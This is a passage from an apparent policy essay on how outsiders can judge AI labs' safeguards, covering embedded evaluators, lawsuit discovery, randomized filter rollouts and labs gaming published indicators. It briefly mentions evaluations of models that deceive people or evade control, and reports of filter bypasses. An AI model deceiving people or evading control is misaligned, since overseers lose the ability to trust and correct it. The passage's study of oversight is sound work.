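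NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who contact it without prior approval. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programs, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

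Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the program, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but also say that it doesn't fulfill Altman's promise. Both points are fair. Evaluators had less access not long before the program. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and confidential information but decided which of that information METR could make public.

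#### A gap in what evaluators study

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, and that testing a finished model just before release can't reveal them. Such testing can't reveal a company's motives either, but an evaluator inside the company might see how a product team responds to a bypass report.

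But the OpenAI assessments focus on whether models deceive people or evade control during training and internal use, and METR's November report on Anthropic covered the pace of research. Neither would explain why a company leaves a chemistry filter weak or keeps a watermark detector off the public web. To find out, outsiders would need an assessment of the safeguards customers encounter and the decisions behind them.

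### Lawsuits and internal documents

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial. This process, called discovery, can uncover documents that companies would not voluntarily show an evaluator. Emails and meeting notes might show whether a company rejected a stronger filter because it was too inaccurate, too expensive or unlikely to impress anyone.

Discovery is slow, and the important documents often stay private because the parties settle first or a judge orders them to keep trade secrets confidential. It also gives a skewed sample, because people sue mainly after something has gone badly wrong, and their lawyers quote the worst emails they can find. One employee's cynical joke about a filter doesn't show why the company shipped it. Budgets, test results and the options managers considered are better evidence.

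Shifting blame is the motive least likely to show up in documents. A company's confidential requests for legal advice are generally protected from discovery, so an outsider may see the usage policy but not the lawyers' advice about it. If a court file contains no documents showing this motive, that is therefore weak evidence that the company didn't have it.

### Measuring misuse during a rollout

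None of these methods measures how many people a weak safeguard deters. A developer could measure this by applying a new filter to randomly chosen accounts before the rest and comparing how many people in each group eventually get forbidden help. Companies routinely introduce new features this way.

The study would have to be large, because misusers are rare. Suppose one account in 10,000 tries to make a fake intimate image, and the developer puts a million accounts in each group, so that each contains about 100 would-be misusers. If 60 succeed under the old filter and 40 under the new one, the difference of 20 is twice the typical random fluctuation of about 10, so it might be luck. With ten million accounts in each group and the same success rates, the counts would be 600 and 400, and the difference of 200 would be more than six times the typical fluctuation of about 32.

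It would be wrong to leave a random group of users with no filter on requests for help with a biological weapon. For grave dangers like this, a developer could instead compare two strong filters, or study only how people behave after a refusal. For lesser harms, it could introduce a filter gradually, which wouldn't remove any existing protection. The developer still wouldn't see people who went to another company's model, so measuring that displacement would require several developers to pool their data or an outside researcher to interview misusers.

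OpenAI can already run a version of this experiment with its watermark. It turned the mark on by default in the EU and left it off elsewhere, so it can compare subscriber cancellation rates in the two places. If cancellations rose by three percentage points in France and one point in Britain, the watermark might explain the two-point difference, though some other event in France could also have caused it. The comparison also wouldn't show what OpenAI risked by acting alone, because its European rivals now have to mark their text too. Still, it would be better evidence of commercial cost than OpenAI's earlier survey.

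### When labs learn what outsiders watch

The main danger in any list of indicators is that labs can use it to learn which behavior earns trust, then improve only that behavior. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

Labs can game each indicator in a different way. If a clearinghouse publishes how long developers take to fix a bypass, a lab can block the exact wording in the report and declare the problem solved, even though slight variations still work. If only severe bypasses count, the lab can dispute the severity. A lab that wants credit for openness can let evaluators examine only its best safeguard.

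Publishing failure rates would also lose its value as evidence if every lab began doing it as a formality. In the worked example, publication counted strongly against theater because a lab engaged in theater was unlikely to publish. The probability that such a lab would publish might then rise from 0.05 to 0.5. Publication would then leave the probability of theater at 55%, higher than before the lab published anything.

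Labs can influence what evaluators test. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). A company knows where its systems are likely to fail, so its suggestions are worth hearing. But if evaluators test only what the company suggests, they will miss the weaknesses it would rather ignore.

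Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures and protect their criteria against gaming. This can probably be reconciled with the call for developers to publish how they grade severity, much as schools publish the syllabus but keep the exam questions secret. A testing body could announce that it will attack chemistry filters without revealing the attacks, and retest a supposed fix with variations the lab has never seen. It could also pick some subjects at random after each release, so that a lab would have to protect all of them to be sure of a good result.

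Surprise tests would also provide evidence about motive. They could compare a lab's safeguards on two subjects that are equally dangerous and equally hard to protect, one that everyone watches and one that nobody expected to be tested. A lab that responds to danger should do about as well on both, while a lab that responds mainly to its audience should do much worse on the unexpected one. The gap between the two results would be harder to fake than either result alone, because the lab could close it only by strengthening safeguards it had no reason to think anyone would check.
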